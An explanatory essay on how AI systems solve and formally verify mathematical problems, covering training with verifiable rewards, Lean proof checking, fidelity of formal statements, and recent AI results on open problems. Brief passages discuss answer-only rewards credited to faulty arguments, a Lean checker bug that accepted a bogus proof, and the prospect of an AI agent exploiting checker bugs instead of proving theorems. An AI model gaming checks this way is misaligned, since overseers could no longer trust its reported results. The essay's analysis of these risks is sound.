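# Are AI systems robustly superhuman at precisely formulated mathematical problems, and is asking good questions a harder test?

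## How AI systems solve mathematical problems and how proofs are checked

AI systems now help to prove mathematical statements that specialists had tried for generations to prove. In November 2026 these came to include the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread out among the whole numbers. One short description of the technology's current abilities is that AI systems are robustly superhuman at precisely formulated problems but weaker at asking questions. A precisely formulated problem is one that somebody has already written down as a definite statement to prove or disprove, or a definite question to answer. Asking questions means producing the problems, conjectures and definitions that a research field then works on.

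In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026), a professor at the University of Toronto, takes as a premise that AI systems will be "robustly superhuman" at most or all of mathematics in the near future. He writes that the systems of September 2026 are arguably worse than people at asking questions, building theories and writing exposition. The claim that AI systems are robustly superhuman at precisely formulated problems is narrower than Litt's premise, but it can be tested against evidence because it concerns systems that already exist.

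### Theorems, conjectures and counterexamples

A theorem is a statement that somebody has proved, such as that the sum of two odd numbers is always even. A proof is a chain of reasoning that covers every case at once. In this example, any two odd numbers can be written as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, so their sum is 2(a + b + 1), which is even because it is twice a whole number.

A conjecture is a statement proposed as probably true but not yet proved. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes (for example, 10 = 3 + 7). Computers have confirmed it for every even number up to four quintillion. Mathematicians count this as evidence but still want a proof, because infinitely many even numbers remain unchecked.

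The formula n² + n + 41 shows why they are so strict. It gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. The number 40 is therefore a counterexample, an object that shows a general statement (here, "this formula always gives a prime") to be false.

An open problem is one whose answer mathematicians do not know at a given time. One example was whether each cell of a 668-by-668 grid can be filled with +1 or −1 so that any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. The grid has 446,224 cells, so nobody can try all the arrangements. The problem was open until 12 August 2026, when three people working with Anthropic's model Claude announced such a grid, as Liu recorded in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

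### How a language model learns to solve problems

Most of these systems have a large language model at their core. Liu, a mathematician at Stanford, describes such a model as a function p_θ, where θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The function's input is any finite sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its output is the probability that each token in a fixed vocabulary comes next. The computer draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

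Training begins with pretraining, in which developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust θ so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. Some then train it further on mathematical papers, web pages and code. *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of AI and formal mathematics by Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), lists two models, LLEMMA and DeepSeekMath, whose scores rose after this further training. But a model can be very good at continuing mathematical prose and still be poor at mathematics. Skuse writes in *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* that OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020 struggled even with school questions because it predicted an answer without intermediate steps.

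The next stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which are training signals that a program computes by checking whether an answer or proof is right. The developer collects problems that allow such a check. For each problem x, the model writes several attempts y, and the checker gives each attempt a reward r(x, y) of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then changes the model's parameters θ to raise the expected reward, E[r(x, y)], averaged over the problems and the attempts the model would make.

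One widely used version weights each attempt by comparing its reward with the average for all attempts at the same problem. Suppose the model tries a problem 16 times and succeeds 4 times, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average reward is 0.25, so each success gets a weight of +0.75 and each failure a weight of −0.25 (before any rescaling). The update makes the tokens in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less probable. If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The useful problems are therefore those the model solves only some of the time. This method doesn't require people to write out example reasoning for the model to copy.

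A program can easily compare a number with the correct one, and benchmark designers have built their tests around that fact. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *First Proof* that every problem in FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred expert-level problems, ends in an integer or a symbolic expression, which suits both automatic grading and reinforcement learning. Because this kind of check covers only the final answer, a faulty argument that happens to reach the right number earns the same reward as a sound one. A proof has to be judged on the argument itself, so developers need another way to check it.

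Models that have gone through this training write out long reasoning before they answer. They try small cases, abandon approaches, and recheck steps. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was an early model of this type. Given more computing time when answering, these models can reason for longer or make more attempts.

Agents can work on a problem for even longer. Liu defines an agent as a model plus a harness, which is all the software around the model. The harness runs the model in a loop. When the model's output contains a request in an agreed format, such as for a literature search, the harness runs the search and appends the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The model can run code, keep notes or start copies of itself on parts of a problem in the same way. In one combinatorics case Liu reports, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra gave an incomplete answer through its ordinary web interface, while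 a harness named Rethlas, running GPT-5.6 Sol, found a counterexample in just under five hours. Liu belongs to the group behind Rethlas and chose the cases, so the comparison shows that a harness can help, but not how often.

### How people and programs check a proof

Traditionally, other experts check a proof by reading it. First Proof, a project that eleven mathematicians began in February 2026, tests AI systems on problems from its contributors' unpublished research. In the first round, anyone could post solutions, and the organisers did not grade them. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reported that some solutions were nearly impossible to vet. Martin Hairer, a Fields Medallist on the team, said in The Star's interview *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* that the models sounded confident throughout and tended to explain the easy steps at length and hurry past the crux.

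For the second round, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues copied the procedure of a mathematics journal (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). They recruited 30 experts, three for each of ten problems, and brought them together at Harvard in June. The solutions were labelled with random animal names so that the referees did not know which system had written them. Each submission of at most twelve pages took the time of two or three referees, who gave the most weight to correctness. They chose from four grades: essentially flawless, minor revisions (a few errors that a reader can readily correct), major revisions (a flaw that takes significant work to repair) and rejection. A solution passed if it received either of the top two grades.

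Another model can do the reading much faster. In Rethlas, one agent writes a candidate proof as a list of lemmas, which are smaller statements on the way to the main one, and a second agent referees it. The referee starts with a fresh context, without the reasoning that led to the proof, and returns lists of critical errors and gaps, with some hints for repair. The two agents repeat this until the referee finds no errors or gaps. It is less clear how reliable a clean report is. Liu describes a number theory manuscript that three frontier models reviewed over twelve rounds without finding a mistake. OSVerify, a checking system from Liu's group, then found one. It uses one agent to propose errors and another to test whether they are real. Jiang and colleagues rank a learned model's critique below a check by a proof assistant, a program that verifies every step of a proof by fixed logical rules.

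Lean is a proof assistant of this kind and also a programming language. Its users write definitions, statements and proofs in code. The theorem about odd numbers looks like this:

```
theorem sum_of_odds (m n : ℤ) (hm : Odd m) (hn : Odd n) : Even (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b + 1, by omega⟩
```

The first line formally states that if the integers m and n are odd, then m + n is even. The next two lines use the definition of "odd" to get numbers a and b with m = 2a + 1 and n = 2b + 1. The last line gives a + b + 1 as the number whose double is m + n and uses `omega` to do the arithmetic. Commands such as `obtain` and `omega` are tactics, small programs that generate candidate proof steps. A bug in a tactic does no harm, because Lean accepts a proof only after its kernel, a small core program, has checked the complete derivation that the tactics produced.

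The words `Odd` and `Even` come from Mathlib, the shared library of definitions and theorems that Lean's users maintain. Mathlib covers much of the undergraduate curriculum and a good deal of graduate material, so someone writing a new proof can cite a known theorem instead of proving it from the axioms. In areas Mathlib does not cover, they have to formalize the background as well.

Lean gives AI developers an automatic check that written proofs lack. Its kernel accepts or rejects a proof without a human referee, and developers can use the result as a reward in training. It can also check proofs too long for people to check themselves, such as the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which reportedly runs to about 17 million lines. But acceptance shows only that one formal statement follows from the declared axioms and libraries. As Jiang and colleagues stress, it does not establish that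 the statement captures the intended problem, or that the result is new or important. When OpenAI released Lean certificates for ten open problems in August 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that mathematicians still had to confirm that each formal statement matched the original question and judge whether the result mattered.

### The three parts of mathematical research

All of these checks start after someone has chosen the question, and the First Proof team has been unusually explicit about how much of mathematics comes before that point. Lauren Williams of Harvard, a member of the team, told The Star that research has three parts. First, a mathematician finds a big question whose study should guide the field. Next, the mathematician develops a framework that breaks the big question into smaller, more tractable ones. Then someone answers the smaller questions and proves the answers correct.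 Williams compares this with laboratory science, where a researcher picks a question, designs an experiment, then performs it and analyses the results.

Abouzaid and colleagues illustrate the division with the Poincaré conjecture, a statement about which three-dimensional shapes count as spheres. They call Grigori Perelman's proof a stunning achievement, but say it depended on William Thurston's new way of thinking about geometric objects and Richard Hamilton's new kind of dynamics for how such objects change. They count new definitions as part of framework-building, and hold that most of the important work in modern research is finding out what the question is and where one can answer it.

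First Proof tests only whether AI systems can prove answers. Its problems are mostly lemmas from larger projects, and each has a proof that its contributor had found and kept off the internet. Those proofs could be at most five pages long in the first round and eight in the second. The team says that identifying such a lemma as a crucial step took significant effort. So by the time an AI system receives a problem, a person has already found the question and built the framework around it.

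Williams explains the restriction by saying that proving is the most measurable part. The team can pose a small, well-defined question and check whether the answer is correct, whereas a big question or a framework from an AI system would be much harder to evaluate. But in June 2026 Abouzaid and colleagues wrote that discovering interesting conjectures and the right definitions is at least as important as proving the conjectures, and that they had no concrete proposal for an experiment to measure it. A high score on First Proof is therefore not evidence either way about whether a system asks good questions.

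### From school arithmetic to open problems, 2019 to 2026

In 2019 Google DeepMind published a set of automatically generated school questions, such as the sum of −841880142.544 and 411127, and the better models got about 35% of them right. On MATH, a 2021 collection of high-school competition problems, the best models at first scored 5%, while a computer science doctoral student scored about 40%. OpenAI's o1 reached 94.8% in 2024, according to Skuse. The same year two Google DeepMind systems scored 28 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, which requires full proofs. That was a silver-medal score, but experts had first translated the problems into formal language, and some solutions took days. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35, a gold-medal result, working in ordinary language and within the contest's time limits.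 The Olympiad's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's entry (Google DeepMind, 2025), while former medallists graded OpenAI's. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* says its entry came from a general-purpose reasoning model. At the July 2026 Olympiad in Shanghai, dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese company RedNote, solved all six problems for the full 42 points, according to Chen's *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026). Huawei also announced a perfect score for its system Celia. Seven of the 666 human contestants also got full marks, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*.

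Contest problems come from a fixed syllabus and always have a solution. Neither is true of open problems, where AI systems have made their progress in less than a year. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro proved several statements from the many problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Liu calls these low-hanging fruit, and some already had published solutions. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved a well-known Erdős conjecture about distances between points in the plane, using a method that many mathematicians thought worthy of a top journal. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic working with Claude, followed on 20 November, sixteen months after the first gold-medal scores.

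## What makes a problem precisely formulated

Number theorists have tried to understand the primes for more than two thousand years, but that aim is too vague for anyone to say what would complete it. The Riemann hypothesis, which grew out of that aim, is an informal but definite statement. It concerns the zeta function, which for s greater than 1 is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …. Mathematicians extend the function to every complex number except 1. (A complex number has the form a + bi, where i is a square root of −1, and a is its real part.) The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. The positions of those zeros control how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from the standard estimate.

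A number theorist would know from this what a proof has to establish, although the description skips details such as how the extension works. A formal statement can't skip them. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, prints the version in Mathlib, which appears here with a comment after each pair of dashes:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ)                            -- for every complex number s,
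    (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)            -- if zeta is zero at s,
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1))   -- and s is not −2, −4, −6, ...,
    (_ : s ≠ 1),                       -- and s is not 1,
    s.re = 1 / 2                       -- then the real part of s is 1/2
```

These lines depend on others, because Mathlib defines the function `riemannZeta` elsewhere. The line about 1 is a precaution. Zeta has no value at 1, but a function in Lean has to return something for every input, so Mathlib assigns a placeholder.

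A problem can be stated in ordinary mathematical prose, as in First Proof, or in code, as in a Lean benchmark.

### Precision without fidelity

A statement can be perfectly precise and still differ from what its author meant to ask. Agreement between the two is called fidelity. Suppose someone wants to state that taking 1 away from a whole number and adding it back changes nothing, and writes this in Lean:

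```
∀ n : ℕ, n - 1 + 1 = n
```

The natural numbers, ℕ, are 0, 1, 2 and so on. They include no negative numbers, so Lean's subtraction on ℕ stops at zero, and 0 − 1 is 0. The equation (n − 1) + 1 = n therefore holds for n = 5 but fails for n = 0, where the left side is 0 + 1 = 1. Lean gives no warning because the statement is well-formed, even though it is false. The author can fix it by using the integers, ℤ, or by requiring n to be at least 1.

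Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives a more famous example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, a post on the Xena blog (12 November 2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard writes it in two lines of Lean with a, b and c in ℕ. The code compiles, but the statement is false because Lean's ℕ includes 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

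An unfaithful formal statement does limited damage if it is false, since nobody can prove it. The mistake is harder to notice when the formal statement is true but the original is not. For example, "n − 1 is at least 0 for every n" is false for ordinary subtraction at n = 0, but it is true for subtraction on ℕ, and Lean will accept a proof of it. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a subtler case. Let n be the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers, and let r = 1/(n + 1). There is no such n, because every natural number equals itself plus 0. But Lean's operation for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. Lean therefore takes n to be 0 and r to be 1, and accepts a proof that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1, whereas a careful human reader would object that r doesn't exist.

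### Four questions about a Lean proof

Buzzard's post on Xena sets out four questions to ask about any Lean proof, particularly one written by AI. Does the Lean statement mean the same thing as the ordinary mathematical one? Does the code compile? Is the theorem it proves really the advertised one? And does the proof take advantage of a bug in the checker? Alpöge released the Riemann proof eight days after the post. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four questions for it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and certified the proof as correct.

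People had established that the formal statement matched the informal one before the proof existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that added a formal statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory have vetted that statement. The project also used its definitions of zeta and related functions to prove Dirichlet's theorem, a classical result about primes. This is some further evidence that the definitions are right, since a serious mistake in them would probably have hindered that proof.

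Alpöge's release contains four other theorems, including the corresponding claim for a wider family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. Mathlib had no ready-made statement of that claim, so people had to read the release's own wording. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, a page on a personal website, shows how much a single symbol matters there. Two of the statements cover only zeros whose real part is strictly greater than 0. Writing "at least 0" would have made both false, because some of these functions have zeros with real part exactly 0.

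Other famous problems take far more reading. When Buzzard wrote, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, needed more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib to define its terms. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite groups. About 5,600 lines of Axiom's AI-generated library contain the definitions needed to state the theorem. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list, and thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's code proves it. This reasoning is sensible, because a badly defined group would leave a real one off the list and make the theorem false, but it is still odd to trust a statement because a machine has proved it.

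When a paper comes with Lean code, its main result has not necessarily been checked. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Buzzard counts 290 theorems among them that come with Lean code. For around 38 of these, or about one in eight, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper contains a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the accompanying code proves only a corollary from the paper, and OpenAI had never claimed otherwise.

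Compiling code at this scale takes a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory, and the company had to lend him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of RAM. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled all 175,187 modules of the Riemann proof without an error, and dozens of people repeated this and got the same exported proof file. That rules out missing files and broken steps, but the proof could still have gaps, because Lean has a keyword, `sorry`, that stands in for a missing proof and produces only a warning.

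Code that compiles may also prove something other than the advertised theorem. It could give the name `RiemannHypothesis` to a trivial statement, or add the desired conclusion as an axiom. To rule this out, the community wrote a separate challenge file that imports only Mathlib and states the theorem without a proof. Two independently written tools, `comparator` and the compare mode of a checker named `con-leche`, then confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's library is exactly the one in the challenge file. Rute (2025) had recommended such files on the Lean community's chat forum the previous December because they "provide a clear target".

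Sutherland also listed the axioms behind the theorems and found only Lean's three standard ones. A hidden `sorry` would have shown up as an extra axiom. A byte-for-byte comparison of the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies ruled out a doctored library.

The remaining risk is a bug in the checker. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits describes a bug that let it get Lean to accept a very short, bogus proof of the theorem. The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to and including 4.33.1, which was used to compile the Riemann library. Lean's acceptance of the library's proof therefore could not settle whether that proof was correct.

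The remedy is to run other checkers, which hopefully don't share the same mistake. The community exported the proof as plain data, so that no malicious code in the source files could interfere, and gave the file to several programs. Nanoda, a checker written in Rust, accepted it after 28 minutes. Lean's official kernel also accepted it. Lean4lean, another independent checker, worked through the compiled modules instead. It stopped at its default step limit on five of them, but accepted all five when Sutherland raised the limit.

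Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, offer a stronger guarantee because each comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof. Breitner wrote con-leche that summer because AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and some people had begun to wonder whether an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of finding a proof (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). He had not seen an agent do so unless someone asked it to.

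### What the Navier–Stokes dispute puts in doubt

Alpöge published no written proof to compare with the Lean code. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations came with both a paper and Lean code, but the two don't match.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite somewhere. In a passage Willison quotes, OpenAI says its agents reached a resolution after about 88 hours and GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours for the Lean version. OpenAI says the Lean code contains formalizations of "the results presented in" its paper.

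Bastounis and colleagues point out that people use "autoformalisation" for two tasks. One is to find any Lean proof of a theorem whose formal statement is already fixed, using a written proof as a guide. The other is to translate a whole text faithfully, including every lemma and argument. Finding a Lean proof doesn't show that the written proof is right.

They demonstrate this with a school-level example. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra Ultra a wrong proof of this claim, which factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The model instead returned a valid Lean proof that uses the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A user who checked only whether the code compiled would have concluded that the original argument was sound.

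In OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work they found two mismatches of a more technical kind. One is in Lemma 8.6 of the paper, which concerns a differential equation Nφ = F on a torus (a square with opposite edges joined). The lemma bounds the solution φ in terms of the given function F:

- in the paper, ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ C · ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- in the Lean code, ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ K · ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

Here ‖F‖ₘ is the largest size reached by F or any of its derivatives up to order m, and C and K are constants that don't depend on F. The Lean bound is weaker because it requires control of one more derivative of F. The other mismatch is in an estimate involving pressure, where the paper's bound depends only on the size of the difference between two flows, while the Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference changes. The two proofs of this estimate also use different arguments.

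Bastounis and colleagues write that the Lean code does show the theorem to be correct, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales 2026), posted three days after their paper, includes the Navier–Stokes result in a list of formalized theorems. The mismatch in Lemma 8.6 may well be harmless, since F has derivatives of every order and the Lean proof reaches the theorem with the weaker bound. But Lean's acceptance of the code doesn't establish that the paper's argument is correct, and the check would not have caught an error in the written proof of Lemma 8.6. The paper therefore still needs referees, which matters because mathematicians will learn the method from the paper and not from the code. OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly.

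Bastounis and colleagues also claim, much more broadly, that no AI system can translate mathematics faithfully in every case. A text can refer to "the smallest n for which this equation has no solution" when no such n exists. Deciding whether it exists is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is to tell whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem. Their result is a theorem about an infinite family of cases, including some designed to be difficult, and people have no general method for them either. It is still possible to check a particular statement, such as Mathlib's five lines.

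The practical evidence from Bastounis and colleagues is more worrying. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with about 45,000 verified declarations. It had relied mainly on other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful. Meta reported that it had formalized 56% of the target statements in one of the books. Jack McCarthy, a member of the Lean community, went through that book and could not find a formalized target statement without a fatal error. This is one reader's judgment of one book, and newer models may do better. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra Ultra about the two Navier–Stokes passages, it described each mismatch in a little over three minutes, although the questions told it where to look.

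### Who decides what the problem is

The headline theorems in OpenAI's Lean code raise a different question of fidelity, which is whether the official problem matches the one experts had in mind. *NavierStokesAndEuler*, OpenAI's description of the code, identifies the theorems with alternatives (C) and (D) in the Clay Institute's official problem statement, written by Charles Fefferman in 2000. Alternative (C) allows the solver to choose an external force that acts on the fluid, and OpenAI's proof uses a very contrived one. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts had been thinking of a fluid with no external force. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told Howlett that the Clay problem is settled but "the most important problem is unsolved".

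So a formal statement can match the official wording even when that wording differs from what most specialists wanted to know, and no proof checker could detect the difference. Not all specialists think the wording was a mistake. Diego Córdoba, who helped develop the approach that uses a force, says that including one makes complete sense because every known fluid is under some external force.

Fefferman made a mathematical decision when he chose what to allow, and it determined what would count as a solution 26 years later. The people who wrote Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis made decisions too, as will whoever writes the thousands of lines behind the Hodge conjecture. People have usually done this work before an AI system receives the problem, as they did with First Proof's lemmas. If they do it carelessly, a system can "refute" a conjecture with a trivial case that its author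 never meant to include.

AI systems now also do part of this work. Axiom's definitions of the exceptional groups came from an AI-generated library, and any long proof requires the solver to formulate lemmas that nobody had posed. This blurs the boundary between solving problems and asking questions.

A solution can also change which question mathematicians ask. Less than two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, three mathematicians proved that its method can never produce a blow-up without an external force. Howlett writes that their proof led specialists to take seriously a possibility few had considered, that the equations blow up only with such a force. By 20 November, according to Torres, Terence Tao was discussing an AI-assisted but still incomplete proof that the equations can blow up without an external force.

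## What "superhuman" means, and the strongest AI results

Once a problem is precisely formulated, we can compare an AI system's work on it with people's. Calling the system superhuman means that it does better than people, but the claim is incomplete until someone specifies which people and in what respect.

### Ahead in what, and of whom

Speed is the simplest advantage. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, and mathematicians expected that translating his proof into Lean would take several years. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic's researchers finished it in 11 days with an internal model. Nobody doubted the theorem, and people knew how to do the work, so the model's only advantage here was speed.

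An AI system may also be cheaper, although that depends heavily on whether the cost includes failed attempts, training and the people who check the output. It may be broader, able to use more areas of mathematics than one person knows. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio thinks the proof of the Riemann hypothesis draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Or the system may solve problems that people could not.

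Each of these claims also needs a comparison class, the people against whom one measures the system:

| | A typical specialist | The best specialist | The whole field over decades |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Faster** | Needs less time than most people in the area | Needs less time than the quickest expert | Does in weeks what the field would do in years |
| **Cheaper** | Costs less than a specialist's time | Costs less than a top expert's time | Costs less than all the field's attempts, failures included |
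| **Broader** | Can work in areas the specialist never studied | Combines areas that no single expert has mastered | Covers everything the field's members know between them |
| **More able** | Solves problems that most specialists can't | Solves problems that the best expert can't | Solves problems that nobody managed to solve |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, calls AI "superhuman at advanced math" in the way that ordinary computers have long been superhuman at basic math. He considers superintelligence a higher bar. A pocket calculator does long division faster than anyone alive, but a patient person could do any division it can. The comparison with basic math therefore understates the strongest AI results, which belong in the bottom right corner of the table.

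A bet that Litt made in March 2025 shows how much one has to specify. He bet Tamay Besiroglu, a cofounder of Mechanize, that by 2030 AI tools would not be able to autonomously write papers as good as the best few of 2025 at a cost comparable to that of human experts. Litt gave odds of 3 to 1, and by February 2026 he expected to lose, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026).

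### What one solved problem shows

An AI system that solves a problem mathematicians had failed to solve for decades is superhuman on that problem, but it may not be better than people at precisely stated problems in general. Suppose that, out of 1,000 problems, the world's mathematicians would solve 600 given enough time. An AI system would solve 300, including 100 that the mathematicians would never solve. People could then solve 400 problems that the system couldn't.

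A list of open problems solved by AI shows only the 100 problems on which AI does better than people, because no person had solved any problem on the list. The 400 on which people do better never appear. In July 2026 Litt said that models were superhuman at some mathematical tasks, and a few landmark results are enough to support that limited claim.

How impressive an AI result is also depends on how hard the field had tried. Mowshowitz quotes one insider who is amazed by AI results in other people's areas but less so in their own, where only one colleague may have seriously attempted the problem in the last decade. The statistician Nate Silver asked what mathematicians would have achieved with the same budget and strong incentives. Nobody appears to have tested this, but Mowshowitz guesses that extra money would not have helped much in the short term, because good mathematicians are scarce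 and take years to train.

### Results from a model working alone

Mathematicians have certainly tried to solve the unit-distance problem. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 unit apart. OpenAI (2026) quotes a 2005 book that calls this possibly the best-known problem in combinatorial geometry.

The corners of a square with sides of length 1 give four such pairs. A large square grid with spacing 1 gives about 2n, because nearly every point has one neighbour to its right and another above it. A grid with spacing 1/5 gives about 6n, because a point well inside it has 12 others at distance 1. Four of them lie five steps along a row or column, and eight lie three steps one way and four the other, since 3² + 4² = 5². By choosing the spacing well for each n, Erdős reached about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant. The term c/log log n shrinks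 towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement gives essentially more pairs, meaning that for any ε > 0 a large enough set has at most n^(1+ε) pairs.

In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model proved this wrong. It showed that, for some fixed δ > 0, there are infinitely many n for which some arrangement of n points has at least n^(1+δ) pairs. The construction uses ever larger number systems from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics. According to Quanta Magazine, nobody had successfully applied that branch to this problem before. OpenAI came across the proof while evaluating the model. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) reports that Litt called it the first result "produced autonomously by an AI" that he found exciting in itself.

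Experts could check the disproof of the unit distance conjecture by reading it. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), Alon, Bloom and their co-authors present a shorter and somewhat more general version that they had verified themselves. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a later Lean version, which is 14,831 lines long and assumes two older theorems without proving them, after a manual check that their statements matched the published ones.

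The model settled Erdős's conjecture, but how many pairs are possible remains open. Will Sawin then went further than the model had, finding an explicit exponent of about 1.014. The best proved upper bound is 4/3, so the true exponent could still be anywhere between the two. Senger had worked mostly from 2015 to 2021 on showing that 4/3 is too high, but got stuck (*An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*, 2026).

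Ten more results came on 1 August from an internal version of OpenAI's next model, Astra. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that there had been no progress on the main question in any of the problems for at least a decade. In one problem, every pair of people in a group is given one of k colours. If the group is large enough, there must be three people whose pairs all have the same colour. For two colours, six people are enough. Astra proved that the number of people needed grows faster than any exponential in k, such as 2ᵏ or 1000ᵏ. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medallist at Cambridge who once worked on the problem, had not necessarily expected to see it solved in his lifetime.

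Another of the ten is the first known non-sofic group. A group is, roughly, a collection of symmetries that can be combined and undone. It is sofic if rearrangements of finite sets can approximate it as closely as one likes. Until August, nobody had shown that any group was not sofic.

OpenAI's staff chose the problems and used the same model to turn its arguments into manuscripts. The model then wrote a Lean certificate for each. The company says "the total number of tokens needed to find solutions to these problems" cost roughly $2,000 at its Sol model's prices. That figure seems to cover all ten problems, or about $200 each. Willison (2026) took it to mean less than $2,000 per problem, which would put the total below $20,000.

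Either figure is far less than the cost of employing a mathematician for a year, but it covers only the searches that led to solutions. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the company had also tried other major problems without success. The figure leaves out those attempts, the model's training and the staff's time. It is good evidence that a solution can be cheap when the model can find one, but much weaker evidence of what it costs to find out which problems the model can solve.

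Alpöge soon gave the same ten problems to Anthropic's Claude Fable, with a generic prompt and no internet access, and had solutions to five within a day. This makes it more believable that Astra needed little help. However, Alpöge already knew that an AI system had solved these problems, a hint that isn't available for new problems.

One of the five was a favourite problem of the computer scientist Henry Yuen. Two players who share entangled particles play many copies of a game at once, and the question is how fast their chance of winning every copy falls as the number of copies grows. Yuen proved in 2016 that it falls at least polynomially, and Astra proved that it falls exponentially. A month before Astra's proof, Yuen had tried GPT-5.5 on the problem, and it had not got very far. By Yuen's account in Mowshowitz's article, Astra's proof starts where the 2016 paper left off and gets past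 its limits with techniques that specialists in operator theory and functional analysis probably know "in some collective fashion". Astra seems to have succeeded because of its broad knowledge, since the techniques already existed but perhaps no one person knew them all.

### A run of several days

The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) let its system work for longer, on a 2009 conjecture by Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis about the limits of quantum computers. The best-known quantum algorithms are fast because their input has a hidden pattern, which a random string of bits almost never has. The conjecture concerns whether a quantum computer could still answer a yes-or-no question about a random string by looking at it exponentially fewer times than an ordinary computer needs to.

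Aaronson and Ambainis turned this into a question about polynomials. If a quantum computer takes T looks, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the bits, with degree at most 2T and values between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is the change in the polynomial when one flips that bit, squared and then averaged over all inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives this example with four bits:

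f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2 when x₂ is 1 and does nothing when x₂ is 0, so its influence is half of 0.04, or 0.02. The conjecture is that, however many bits there are, some bit has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, where v measures how much the polynomial varies and d is its degree. If this is true, an ordinary computer can simulate the quantum one. It reads an influential bit, finds another in the polynomial that remains, and repeats this until hardly any variation is left. The number of bits it reads would grow like a power of T, which would rule out an exponential advantage for the quantum computer on nearly all strings.

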